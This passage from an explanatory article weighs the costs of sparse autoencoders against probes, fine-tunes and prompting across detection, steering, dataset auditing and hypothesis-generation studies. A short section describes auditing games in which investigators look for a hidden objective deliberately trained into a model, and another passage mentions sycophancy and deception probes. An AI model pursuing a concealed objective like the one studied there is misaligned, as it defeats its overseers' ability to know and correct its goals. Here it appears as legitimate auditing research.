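Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor transfer. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the relevant directions. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, in which case a sparse probe would be as likely to rely on them as on the real signal.

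Marks expects that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. If he is right, the results are weak evidence about how good the SAEs are. They would still be a reason not to train an SAE to build classifiers, because a better SAE would not produce better classifiers either.

### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

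The strongest case for SAE probes comes from a product described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, could not train the detector on real customers' data for privacy reasons, so it trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones in English and Japanese.

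The detector reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs as a "sidecar" alongside the model that answers the customer. Goodfire trained its own SAE for the sidecar model, with 32,768 latents. On real messages, the SAE probes found a larger share of the personal data than ordinary probes did, including attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire also reports that its probe costs 10 to 500 times less than asking a large language model to judge each message. This saving comes from probing a small model, and Goodfire states that it applies to ordinary probes as well. It therefore cannot count towards repaying the dictionary. The three comparisons give quite different answers:

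| SAE probe compared with | Quality | Running cost of the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 4.1 as a judge | Comparable | 10 or 500 times lower |
| Ordinary probes on the same sidecar | Better on real messages | About the same |
| A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model | Equal on exact matches, worse on partial ones | Needs a considerably larger model |

Only the middle row shows what the dictionary itself contributes. Goodfire doesn't give the number of training tokens, but 1 to 8 billion would be typical. By the same formulas as before, training would cost between $10 and $81. If each extra piece of personal data caught were worth one cent to Rakuten, the dictionary would pay for itself after 1,000 to 8,100 pieces. A company with millions of users could reach that number with a single detector, so reusing the dictionary would hardly matter.

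The fine-tuned DeBERTa is a stronger baseline because it found at least as much of the personal data and doesn't need the sidecar. Running Llama 3.1 8B as far as the SAE's layer costs about $8 per billion tokens at the assumed GPU price. After 10 billion tokens, the sidecar has cost as much as the higher estimate for the dictionary. A probe on the product's own model would avoid this expense.

Goodfire responds that a team can train an SAE once and use it for many tasks, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training, or a second model beside it, for each new kind of detector. Once the sidecar is running, adding another probe costs almost nothing. That is a good reason to prefer probes to fine-tunes when a company needs many detectors, but it applies to ordinary probes too. To attribute the advantage to the SAE, Goodfire would have to show that SAE probes keep their lead on other tasks, and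 the report covers only personal data.

SAE probes may have won here and lost elsewhere for several reasons. Goodfire suggests that the change from synthetic to real messages was larger than the shifts in earlier studies, and that a smaller dictionary may have helped. Its probes also classified single tokens rather than whole prompts, and many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. In a separate comparison on synthetic data, SAE probes won on Japanese and mixed-language messages but not on English ones. A team with a similar problem has reason to try an SAE probe, but the harassment team, if it has real conversations to label, is closer to the conditions in which SAE probes lost.

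### A published figure for training cost

At least one comparison, *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026), reports the compute used to train SAE probes. It builds filters for AI agents that hold private records, to flag requests for information that the person asking should not have, such as an insurance agent asking for details that a patient meant only for a doctor. Linear probes were slightly more accurate than SAE probes and took the same compute to run. *NeuroFilter* puts training at 2.47 × 10⁹ FLOPs for the linear probe and 1.007 × 10¹⁶ for the SAE probe, about four million times as much.

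The SAE figure is too small to cover training a typical dictionary. It is about one eleven-thousandth of the estimate for the Gemma Scope example, and a seventeenth of the compute needed to train one of the small research dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The linear probe's figure is low too. Running a single token through the first 21 layers of Gemma 2 9B takes 8.4 × 10⁹ FLOPs, so 2.47 × 10⁹ can hardly include collecting activations from a model of that size. Both methods probably take much more compute than these figures, and the ratio between them could be quite different. A full count would not make the SAE probe the better choice here, because it was less accurate and took at least as much compute to run.

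## Results over hundreds of concepts and on steering

Training a sparse autoencoder should be easiest to justify when a team wants to work with hundreds of concepts in the same model. The AxBench tests by Wu and colleagues come closest to that situation, with 500 concepts for each of four sites (layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B).

### How AxBench scores a method

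Each concept is the description of a Gemma Scope latent, taken from the website Neuronpedia. Typical examples are "layout attributes in a UI design context" and "biographical information about a person".

Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which express it. The test examples are harder because some use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, for instance, a test example might mention a bank that lends money.

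In the steering test, the model answers general instructions while each method tries to work the concept into the reply. GPT-4o mini then rates the reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the reply relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring in their reply to AxBench. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. This reply scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When they used a latent for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it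 did not follow the instruction.

| Method | Detection, mean AUROC | Steering, mean score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tune | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent given by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

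ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, is a method that Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. It learns a single vector w for each concept and uses it for both tasks. The detection score for a token with activation h is ReLU(h · w). During training, the method also adds w to the activations, scaled by the average of the k highest detection scores in the text, and adjusts w to minimise

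−Σ log P(next token, with w added) + λ Σ |detection scores outside the top k|

The left-hand term rewards a vector that makes the model more likely to write the example texts. The right-hand term keeps the detection score low on most tokens.

### Detection across 500 concepts

Choosing the SAE latent by its description requires no labelled examples, but the resulting AUROC of 0.695 is far below the probe's 0.940. Choosing the latent with the 144 labelled examples raises the AUROC to 0.917, so most of the SAE's deficit comes from relying on the descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions tend to cover individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

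Better descriptions might close much of the gap. But using labels to close it means the SAE no longer saves labeling work, and the same 144 labels would train a more accurate probe.

Detection in AxBench seems fairly easy, because the word-count baseline does about as well as the SAE with a label-selected latent. The baseline is a logistic regression on how often each word appears, and it does not use the model's activations. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical patterns in text written by a language model. The benchmark may therefore provide little evidence about concepts that have no characteristic vocabulary, such as a model's intention to deceive.

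Real text contains far fewer positive examples than the balanced test does. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, which left about 1% of the examples positive, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

### Steering across 500 concepts

Prompting is the best steering method in AxBench, and it needs no training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote a detailed instruction for each concept to use in the prompts. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored about 1.07, compared with 0.19 or less for the SAE.

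The SAE beat some of the baselines that take less compute to train. A linear probe's direction scored only 0.098 on steering, despite being one of the best detectors, and choosing the SAE latent for its detection accuracy made steering slightly worse. A direction that separates two sets of texts doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. But the SAE's advantage over the probe has little practical value, since both scores are close to zero and difference in means does better than either with almost no training compute.

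Steering with any of these vectors also has a per-task cost, because the best strength for adding the vector varies between concepts and someone has to choose it. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and used five instructions to choose among them, which makes 70 replies and 210 ratings. At their GPT-4o mini prices, the search costs about 2.5 cents per concept, assuming that each rating involves reading 400 tokens and writing 100.

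A LoRA fine-tune needs no such search. Its training compute costs 1.1 to 1.6 cents and its 72 generated examples cost less than half a cent, for a total of at most about 2 cents. The earlier estimate that a dictionary breaks even with LoRA after 10,000 to 15,000 concepts does not include the cost of tuning latents. With a strength search like the one in AxBench, a latent costs more per concept than a fine-tune, so the dictionary never breaks even. A team could avoid the search cost by using one strength for every concept, but steering would be worse for some concepts.

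### A supervised dictionary of 16,000 concepts

Wu and colleagues wanted to show that supervised methods could also work at the scale of an SAE. They used ReFT-r1 and difference in means to train one vector for each of about 16,000 Neuronpedia descriptions per model, and released the sets of vectors as replacements for existing SAEs. They claim that such supervised dictionaries perform better than SAEs "at a lower cost".

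The AxBench results support the claim about performance. The claim about cost is harder to check, because Wu and colleagues report their training settings and the price of their data, but not their GPU hours. The estimates below are original calculations for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at the same GPU price as before.

1. Data. If all 16,000 concepts had 144 examples of their own, at no more than $0.00006 each, the data would cost at most about $140. Because the concepts share their negative examples, the true maximum is the $69 calculated earlier.
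2. Training. ReFT-r1 makes three passes over examples that average 79 tokens. With 144 examples per concept, training all 16,000 vectors takes 2 to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or $28 to $42.
3. Choosing the settings. The listed options for ReFT-r1 allow 192 combinations. Trying all of them on the ten tuning concepts would cost another $21 to $31.

ReFT-r1 costs between $118 and $142 in total. Difference in means needs no gradients and has no settings to tune, so its compute costs at most $2, and nearly all of the expense is for data.

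The SAE that Wu and colleagues used at this layer has 131,072 latents, eight times the number of directions in the supervised dictionary. An SAE with 16,384 latents might be a fairer comparison. Training it on 4 billion tokens would cost about $51 in compute.

| Dictionary, layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B | Directions | Total cost | Cost per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large SAE, with naming | 131,072 | $176–$601 | 0.13–0.46 cents |
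| Small SAE, with naming | 16,384 | $54–$107 | 0.33–0.65 cents |
| ReFT-r1 | 16,000 | $118–$142 | 0.74–0.89 cents |
| Difference in means | 16,000 | $70–$71 | 0.44 cents |

The ReFT-r1 dictionary takes less compute to train than the large SAE, as Wu and colleagues claim, but more than an SAE of its own size. It also takes more compute per direction than either SAE. Including trial runs for the SAEs could change these comparisons, since the table counts trial runs only for ReFT-r1. The ReFT-r1 figure could also fall, because the method's performance levelled off before it had used all 144 examples.

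Supervised methods have a much clearer cost advantage when a team needs only some of the concepts. Difference-in-means vectors for 500 concepts cost a little over $2, including data, while an SAE costs the same whether the team uses 500 of its latents or all of them.

Wu and colleagues concede a limitation of supervised methods, which need the concepts named in advance. Their own list consists of descriptions of SAE latents, so somebody had to train an SAE and name its latents before they could train their alternative. But a team that knows what it wants to detect can write its own list, and a language model could suggest thousands of further concepts, so the SAE's full cost doesn't necessarily belong in the supervised dictionary's total. A list made this way might still omit concepts that the model under study uses and nobody would think of.

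### Vectors for new concepts without new examples

A supervised dictionary can also reduce the training needed for concepts that it doesn't contain. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to produce a concept's ReFT-r1 vector from a description of the concept. They trained this generator on their large dictionary and tested it on 500 held-out concepts.

| Layer 20 | ReFT-r1, trained on examples | ReFT-r1, generated from a description | SAE |
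|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Gemma 2 2B | 0.965 | 0.945 | 0.755 |
| Detection, Gemma 2 9B | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.631 |
| Steering, Gemma 2 2B | 0.509 | 0.415 | 0.151 |
| Steering, Gemma 2 9B | 0.630 | 0.466 | 0.191 |

Like an SAE, the generator takes a lot of compute to train, then needs only a description and a little compute for each new concept. It did far better than the SAE on both tasks, which makes it a stronger alternative to the SAE than a probe trained afresh for each concept. However, it can't discover a concept that nobody has described. All 500 test concepts also came from the same source as its training data, so it might do worse with descriptions that users write themselves.

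The vectors can also be transferred between models. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for the same concepts on both Gemma 2 models and fitted a linear map, with an offset, from one set to the other. On held-out concepts, vectors mapped from the 2B model to the 9B model had a detection AUROC of 0.974 and a steering score of 0.541, compared with 0.966 and 0.630 for vectors trained on the 9B model. A team that switches to another model in the same family might therefore keep much of its supervised dictionary, but it would have to train enough vectors on the new model to fit the map.

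### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

The poor steering scores may be due to the choice of latents rather than the dictionary as a whole. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to certain words in the input from latents that cause the model to write certain words. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up far enough makes the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". Another, in layer 22, hardly responds to the word "hair" but makes the model write fluently about hair.

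Descriptions based on the text that activates a latent can't distinguish these two cases. Arad and colleagues propose an output score that does:

1. Project the latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary and keep the 20 tokens that it promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up strongly.
3. Find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction, and multiply its probability p by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.
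4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

A high score means the latent makes the model write the words its direction points to. Scoring a latent takes one short run of the model and no labelled data. By the usual formula, scoring all 131,072 latents in the example dictionary takes about as much compute as one LoRA fine-tune, so it adds almost nothing to F.

Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

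| Steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

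The filtered SAE scored about three times as high as the SAE in Wu and colleagues' results. But much of that improvement came before Arad and colleagues applied any filter. At layer 31, rerunning the test without the filter raised the SAE's score from 0.140 to 0.387, and adding the filter raised it to 0.470. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the language-model judge may be unstable. Either could have changed the baselines' scores too, but Arad and colleagues did not rerun the baselines. So although their figures are good evidence that the filter helps, they only weakly support the claim that a filtered SAE is nearly as good as LoRA.

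The filter also changes which concepts are counted, because the filtered score averages only the latents that passed, while LoRA's score averages all 500 concepts. In a separate sample of latents from every layer, a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The filter therefore raises the SAE's average score partly by reducing the number of tasks the SAE can serve.

Selecting several latents might recover some of those tasks. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that one concept is often split among several latents, so picking the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction for the concept tended to steer about equally well, and adding them may improve the selection. A team that needs a probe to find such latents would have to count the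 probe in the SAE's per-task cost.

### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the selection. Instead of asking a language model to describe each latent, they matched latents to the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, a family of question-and-answer sites covering subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each latent and post, they computed the share of tokens on which the latent was active. The latent counted as detecting a tag if this share exceeded a threshold, and they scored every pairing of latent and tag with a modified F1 score:

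2TP / (2TP + wFP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives, and π is the share of posts that have the tag. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, so for a tag on 1% of posts, one false positive counts as much as about ten false negatives. This favours latents that are active on much of a post when the tag is its main subject.

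They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best remaining pairs. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions and used cross-validation to keep the choice of strength separate from the final score.

On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, though prompting still did better. A random sample of 100 latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions performed about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found, so a more generous judge probably doesn't explain the improvement. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that most of the gain came from matching latents to tags.

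The comparison with LoRA is indirect because Jørgensen and Hansen used the published LoRA score instead of training LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. That score comes from Neuronpedia descriptions and from fine-tunes trained on generated text. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those descriptions, probably because a simple label such as "baseball" is easier to follow, and LoRA might well have scored higher on the tags for the same reason.

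The 50 pairs are also the concepts that the dictionary represents best. Testing on them is a fair way to show that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, which was Jørgensen and Hansen's aim, but it doesn't measure how well the SAE would steer towards a concept that a team chose itself. A fair test of that would start with a list of concepts the team wants, count those without a good latent as failures, and train LoRA on the same posts.

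Matching latents to tags also raises the per-task cost. Most forums took up to 24 hours on one H100 node. If the node had a single GPU, the cost was at most $48 for 50 concepts at each of two layers, or about 50 cents per concept at each layer. This includes the steering tests, so matching alone would cost less. A LoRA fine-tune with generated examples costs 2 cents or less.

The tags were free because users had already added them, but a team with a new concept might have to pay for labels. The procedure needs at least 50 positive posts, close to the 72 examples that LoRA used in AxBench, so it requires little or no less labelling than LoRA. It is a reasonable way to find out what the latents do if the dictionary can be downloaded and the tags are free, but it doesn't justify the cost of training a new dictionary for steering.

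Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with latents for that purpose either. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right. Their method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs, so the result may depend on the model or the dictionary.

### A vision study that reports both training costs

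*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compares training compute in work on images. It uses SAEs to improve CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written labels. The method encodes an image's activation vector with an SAE, amplifies the active latents, and adds the resulting change to the original vector. The SAE trains on unlabeled images.

| Training compute per image, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Billion FLOPs |
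|---|---|
| SAE, with stored activations | 0.014 |
| SAE, including the run of CLIP | 8.7 |
| LoRA | 26.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.2 |

Per image, training the SAE takes about a third as much compute as either kind of fine-tuning. The gap grows with more passes over the data, because CLIP has to process each image only once for the SAE but on every pass for LoRA. With ten passes, LoRA would take about 30 times as much compute as the SAE.

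This is consistent with SAEs for language models taking much more compute to train. In the Gemma 2 9B example, training the SAE also takes less compute per token than training LoRA, by a factor of roughly 2.6 to 4. The SAE takes over 10,000 times as much compute in total because it trains on 8 billion tokens, while LoRA trains on about 206,000. Chatzoudis and colleagues could train their SAEs on small image datasets because each SAE had only 3,072 latents and served a narrow range of images.

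The standard SAE raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points on the three main datasets. Training the SAE with class labels seems to help a good deal more on at least one of them, CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of everyday object. With the smaller of the two main CLIP models, the standard SAE raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.5 points, and the SAE trained with labels raised it by 9.6. The paper doesn't report accuracy for LoRA or full fine-tuning, so its figures don't show that the SAE matches their accuracy with less compute.

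The main results also involve no reuse, because Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each dataset. They also tried one SAE trained on all three. It raised accuracy by about 3 points or more on two of the datasets but lowered it by 3 points on the third, a set of bird photographs. On aircraft images, which were not in its training data, it lowered accuracy from 24.9% to 18.6%. They avoided most of these losses by leaving an image's activations unchanged whenever the SAE reconstructed them badly, but they then hardly used the SAE on the bird and aircraft datasets.

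It is also unclear how much of the improvement requires a dictionary. Chatzoudis and colleagues prove that, before a final rescaling, their method changes an activation vector x into

x + α(x − b) + αε

where b is close to the average activation, α sets the strength, and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE were perfect, ε would be zero, and the method would simply push each image further from the average. Anyone can do that by computing the average activation, without training an SAE. Their main comparisons don't include this baseline, which would cost less than the SAE and could turn out to work just as well.

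## Results where no labelled examples exist

Every test described so far began with a concept that somebody had already named, and Peng and colleagues think this explains why SAEs did badly in them. A researcher who wants a detector for basketball players already has the concept and only has to find it in the text, whereas one who wants to know what makes people click on a headline has to discover the concept. Peng and colleagues call the second kind of concept unknown, even if it turns out to be something as familiar as surprise.

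### The argument from missing labels

The argument for buying a dictionary for this kind of work has four premises:

1. The user does not know which concept to look for.
2. Nobody can label examples of a concept before naming it, so the user can't buy labels for a probe in advance.
3. A dictionary already contains thousands of candidate concepts, and the user can rank them at once by how well they fit the question.
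4. Other ways of finding candidates cost more or work less well.

If all four hold, the baseline's per-task cost is high, and a dictionary could repay its up-front cost after very few tasks.

The second premise is true but rules out less than it seems to. A publisher with click counts for every headline has labels for the outcome and lacks them only for the concept that explains it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that extracting concepts with an SAE requires no labels but is still useful on labelled data. Outcome labels are also useful for training competing methods.

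Peng and colleagues support the fourth premise, an empirical claim, with two main examples. One is research that traces which concepts a language model uses when it adds numbers or writes a poem. The other is a method the same five researchers developed for generating hypotheses about text.

### Faults in datasets

The harassment team wants to know whether its harassing and harmless examples differ in an irrelevant way that a detector could exploit. Smith and colleagues found such a difference through an SAE latent, which showed that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed it from linear probes alone, without reading through the data. At the assumed wage of $80 an hour, saving two hours of reading would cover the $155 cost of the dictionary.

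Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. One latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The last token was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and a space in the human ones.

The researchers then looked for the same fault without an SAE. They trained an ordinary logistic regression to tell the two kinds of writing apart and ran it over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The tokens with the highest scores were punctuation. The dataset's existing labels were enough to reveal the problem, without any labels for punctuation.

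By the earlier formulas, running Gemma 2 9B up to layer 20 on 2.8 million tokens costs about three cents. The activations take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a team that stores them can inspect more probes on the same model for almost nothing. These figures are original calculations. The probe therefore undermines the fourth premise for this task, though someone still has to read the text it scores highest.

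Kantamneni and colleagues see two remaining advantages for SAEs. Public dictionaries already have descriptions on Neuronpedia, so a user can start reading immediately. An SAE also splits the difference between two classes into several latents, while a probe combines it into one score. If two datasets differed in both punctuation and spelling, the probe's top examples might show only the stronger difference. A team could correct that difference and train another probe to find the next, but it would have to repeat the process for each one.

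Latents can also expose wrong labels. CoLA is an established dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the label were ungrammatical. They then used three language models to classify 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

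The single latent did better on the mislabelled sentences than a 128-latent SAE probe, and much better than logistic regression. This makes sense because a classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors. But the latent was no more accurate than logistic regression over all the sentences, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also found mislabelled sentences by reading the cases where logistic regression disagreed with CoLA.

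The grammar latent came from a dictionary with about a million latents. By the earlier formulas, training a dictionary of that width on 16 billion tokens would cost about $1,200. Having the three language models judge the 1,000 sentences would cost about 90 cents, assuming 100 tokens per judgement at $3 per million tokens. For a team that already suspects its labels, asking language models is the better choice.

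An ordinary probe is less useful when nobody knows what to compare. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for unexpected links between prompts and responses in the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. They used an SAE on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, which served only to read the text. For each pair of latents, they measured how often one was active in the prompt and the other in the response. The 61,521 described latents form about 3.8 billion such pairs, so training a probe for each would be infeasible.

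In a sample of 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompt correlated with a latent for "hope" in the response. The responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the data. Tulu-3 learned to write this sentence too, and also wrote it in answers to some programming questions. A language model that looked for correlations in the same data missed this one.

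All four premises seem to hold in the Tulu-3 case, at least against that baseline. Counting phrases that recur across responses might also have found the sentence, with far less computation. Counting would have been less useful for finding a link that has no fixed wording, such as one between a topic and a tone.

### Removing a known bias without labels for it

Sometimes a team knows which concept is causing trouble but has no examples that separate it from the concept it wants. The first premise is then false, but a dictionary might still help. SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024), is meant for this situation. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes the procedure:

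1. Train a classifier on the biased data.
2. Find the SAE latents that most affect its output.
3. Have a person inspect each latent and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero, and optionally train the classifier further.

The test used biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so a probe trained on it could succeed by detecting gender. On test data without this correlation, that probe was only 63% accurate, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unbiased data. SHIFT with further training also reached 93%.

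The post then reports results for a much simpler method, which deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and trains an ordinary probe on what remains. In the table, the worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the probe is least accurate.

| Correction to the biased probe | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 76% |
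| SHIFT, only the 10 latents at the model's input | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Removing the ten latents at the input, which represent little more than individual words, produced most of SHIFT's effect. This suggests that SHIFT worked here largely by deleting gendered words indirectly.

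The comparison slightly favors word deletion. At layer 4, where SHIFT was tested, deletion did a little worse than SHIFT even before SHIFT's further training. Deletion won at layer 1, but a team without unbiased data could not easily have known that layer 1 was better.

Word deletion is still far cheaper. It needs only a short list of words, whereas SHIFT needs SAEs for several parts of the model and a person to judge the latents for each new classifier. At one minute each, judging 55 latents costs about $73. SHIFT therefore costs more per task than word deletion, and its results here were no better, so reusing the SAEs would never recover the cost of training them.

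Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He maintains that the conceptual argument still holds, because word deletion works only when a bias has telltale words, and a model's tendency to flatter its users, for example, has none. The only other technique he knows of that can work without labels isolating the concept is concept bottleneck networks, which build named concepts into the classifier.

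*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* proposes a harder test, using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception. Later studies applied similar methods to more complex datasets with promising results, but the post considers their settings artificial too. It calls for improvements large enough to "justify the extra cost and complexity of training SAEs". A commenter adds that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing about it beforehand. For that use, SHIFT would compete with methods for finding faults in datasets, including the three-cent probe.

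### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Marks and his colleagues also used SAEs in an auditing game, in which investigators try to discover an objective that other researchers have trained into a model. The investigators have no examples of the objective, so they can't train a probe for it. Marks lists the game among the tasks where SAE techniques at first seemed the best available, but semantic search over the training data then proved to be a good baseline.

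Semantic search uses an embedding model, which turns each document into a vector so that documents with similar meanings have similar vectors. The investigator types a query and reads the closest matches. Embedding the documents also has an up-front cost, but processing a billion tokens of training data with a 300-million-parameter model would cost only about 80 cents at the assumed GPU price.

Marks concludes that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. But this conclusion applies only to investigators who have the training data. An outside auditor who has a model's weights but not its data could still train an SAE.

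Semantic search also works less well for properties that a text has but doesn't mention. Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop". An embedding search returned a document about repetitive loops, while a search with SAE latents returned one that repeated itself. Across six text collections, the SAE search generally matched or beat the baselines on queries of this kind. It did best on text that resembled the SAE's training data, and combining it with the strongest embedding method worked better than either alone.

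### Hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

The clearest savings come from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Movva, Peng and colleagues. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which speeches in the US Congress came from Republicans:

1. Turn each text into a single vector with an embedding model, and train a small SAE on these vectors.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that leaves only the required number in use, usually 20.
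3. Show a language model texts that activate each chosen latent strongly and weakly, and ask it for the concept that distinguishes them.
4. Generate three descriptions per latent, test each on 200 texts, and keep the one that matches the latent best.

The SAE saves money because it selects which concepts are worth describing. A language model would have to make about 2.3 million judgements to score 20 written hypotheses directly on 114,000 speeches. HypotheSAEs needs about 12,000 judgements, regardless of the number of speeches.

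This shortcut is safe only if a description predicts the outcome nearly as well as its latent does. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active, Ẑ be 1 when the described concept is present, and Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Movva and colleagues measure how well a latent predicts the outcome by the gap

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

and they define S(Ẑ) in the same way for the description. They prove that

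|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − m) / min(Pr[Z = 0], Pr[Ẑ = 0])

where m is the smaller of two rates: how often the latent is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the latent is active. Suppose a latent has a gap of 0.30, both rates are 0.9, and the latent and the concept each appear in 5% of texts. The description can then lose at most 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.11, so its own gap is at least 0.19.

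Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three alternatives. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, which a language model then names. HypoGeniC uses a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples and revise them. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. The results below are for the speeches, with 20 hypotheses per method.

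| Method | Time, minutes | Language-model cost | Statistically significant hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18.1 | $1.29 | 15 |
| HypotheSAEs with one untested description per latent | 7.9 | $0.15 | – |
| BERTopic | 3.0 | $0.19 | 10 |
| HypoGeniC | 575.4 | $11.02 | 5 |
| NLParam | 904.9 | $69.92 | 8 |

The running times include training the SAE on a single A6000 GPU. The dollar figures seem to cover only language-model tokens, not the GPU or the embeddings. Charging $2 an hour for HypotheSAEs' full 18.1 minutes of GPU time adds 60 cents, for a total of $1.89, which is still about a sixth of HypoGeniC's token cost. HypoGeniC and NLParam also processed only 20,000 speeches, while HypotheSAEs used all 114,000.

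Training takes so little compute because the SAE has only about 1,000 latents and each speech is a single vector, rather than one vector per token. By the earlier formula, a hundred passes over the speeches would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, roughly 500,000 times less than the Gemma Scope example. A single task is enough to justify that much compute, so a researcher can train a new SAE for every dataset and discard it afterwards.

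This is good evidence that SAEs can be worth training, but it provides little support for training large dictionaries on a language model's activations. HypotheSAEs doesn't use such a dictionary, and its low cost depends on covering only one collection of text.

HypotheSAEs improves on BERTopic in quality but not in cost. Across datasets of speeches, headlines and restaurant reviews, 45 of HypotheSAEs' 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with 23 for BERTopic. The difference was largest for headlines, where HypotheSAEs produced 15 significant hypotheses and BERTopic produced one. Movva and colleagues still recommend BERTopic as a baseline for researchers with few resources. They also report that HypotheSAEs costs about the same as BERTopic when its descriptions are left untested, and still outperforms it.

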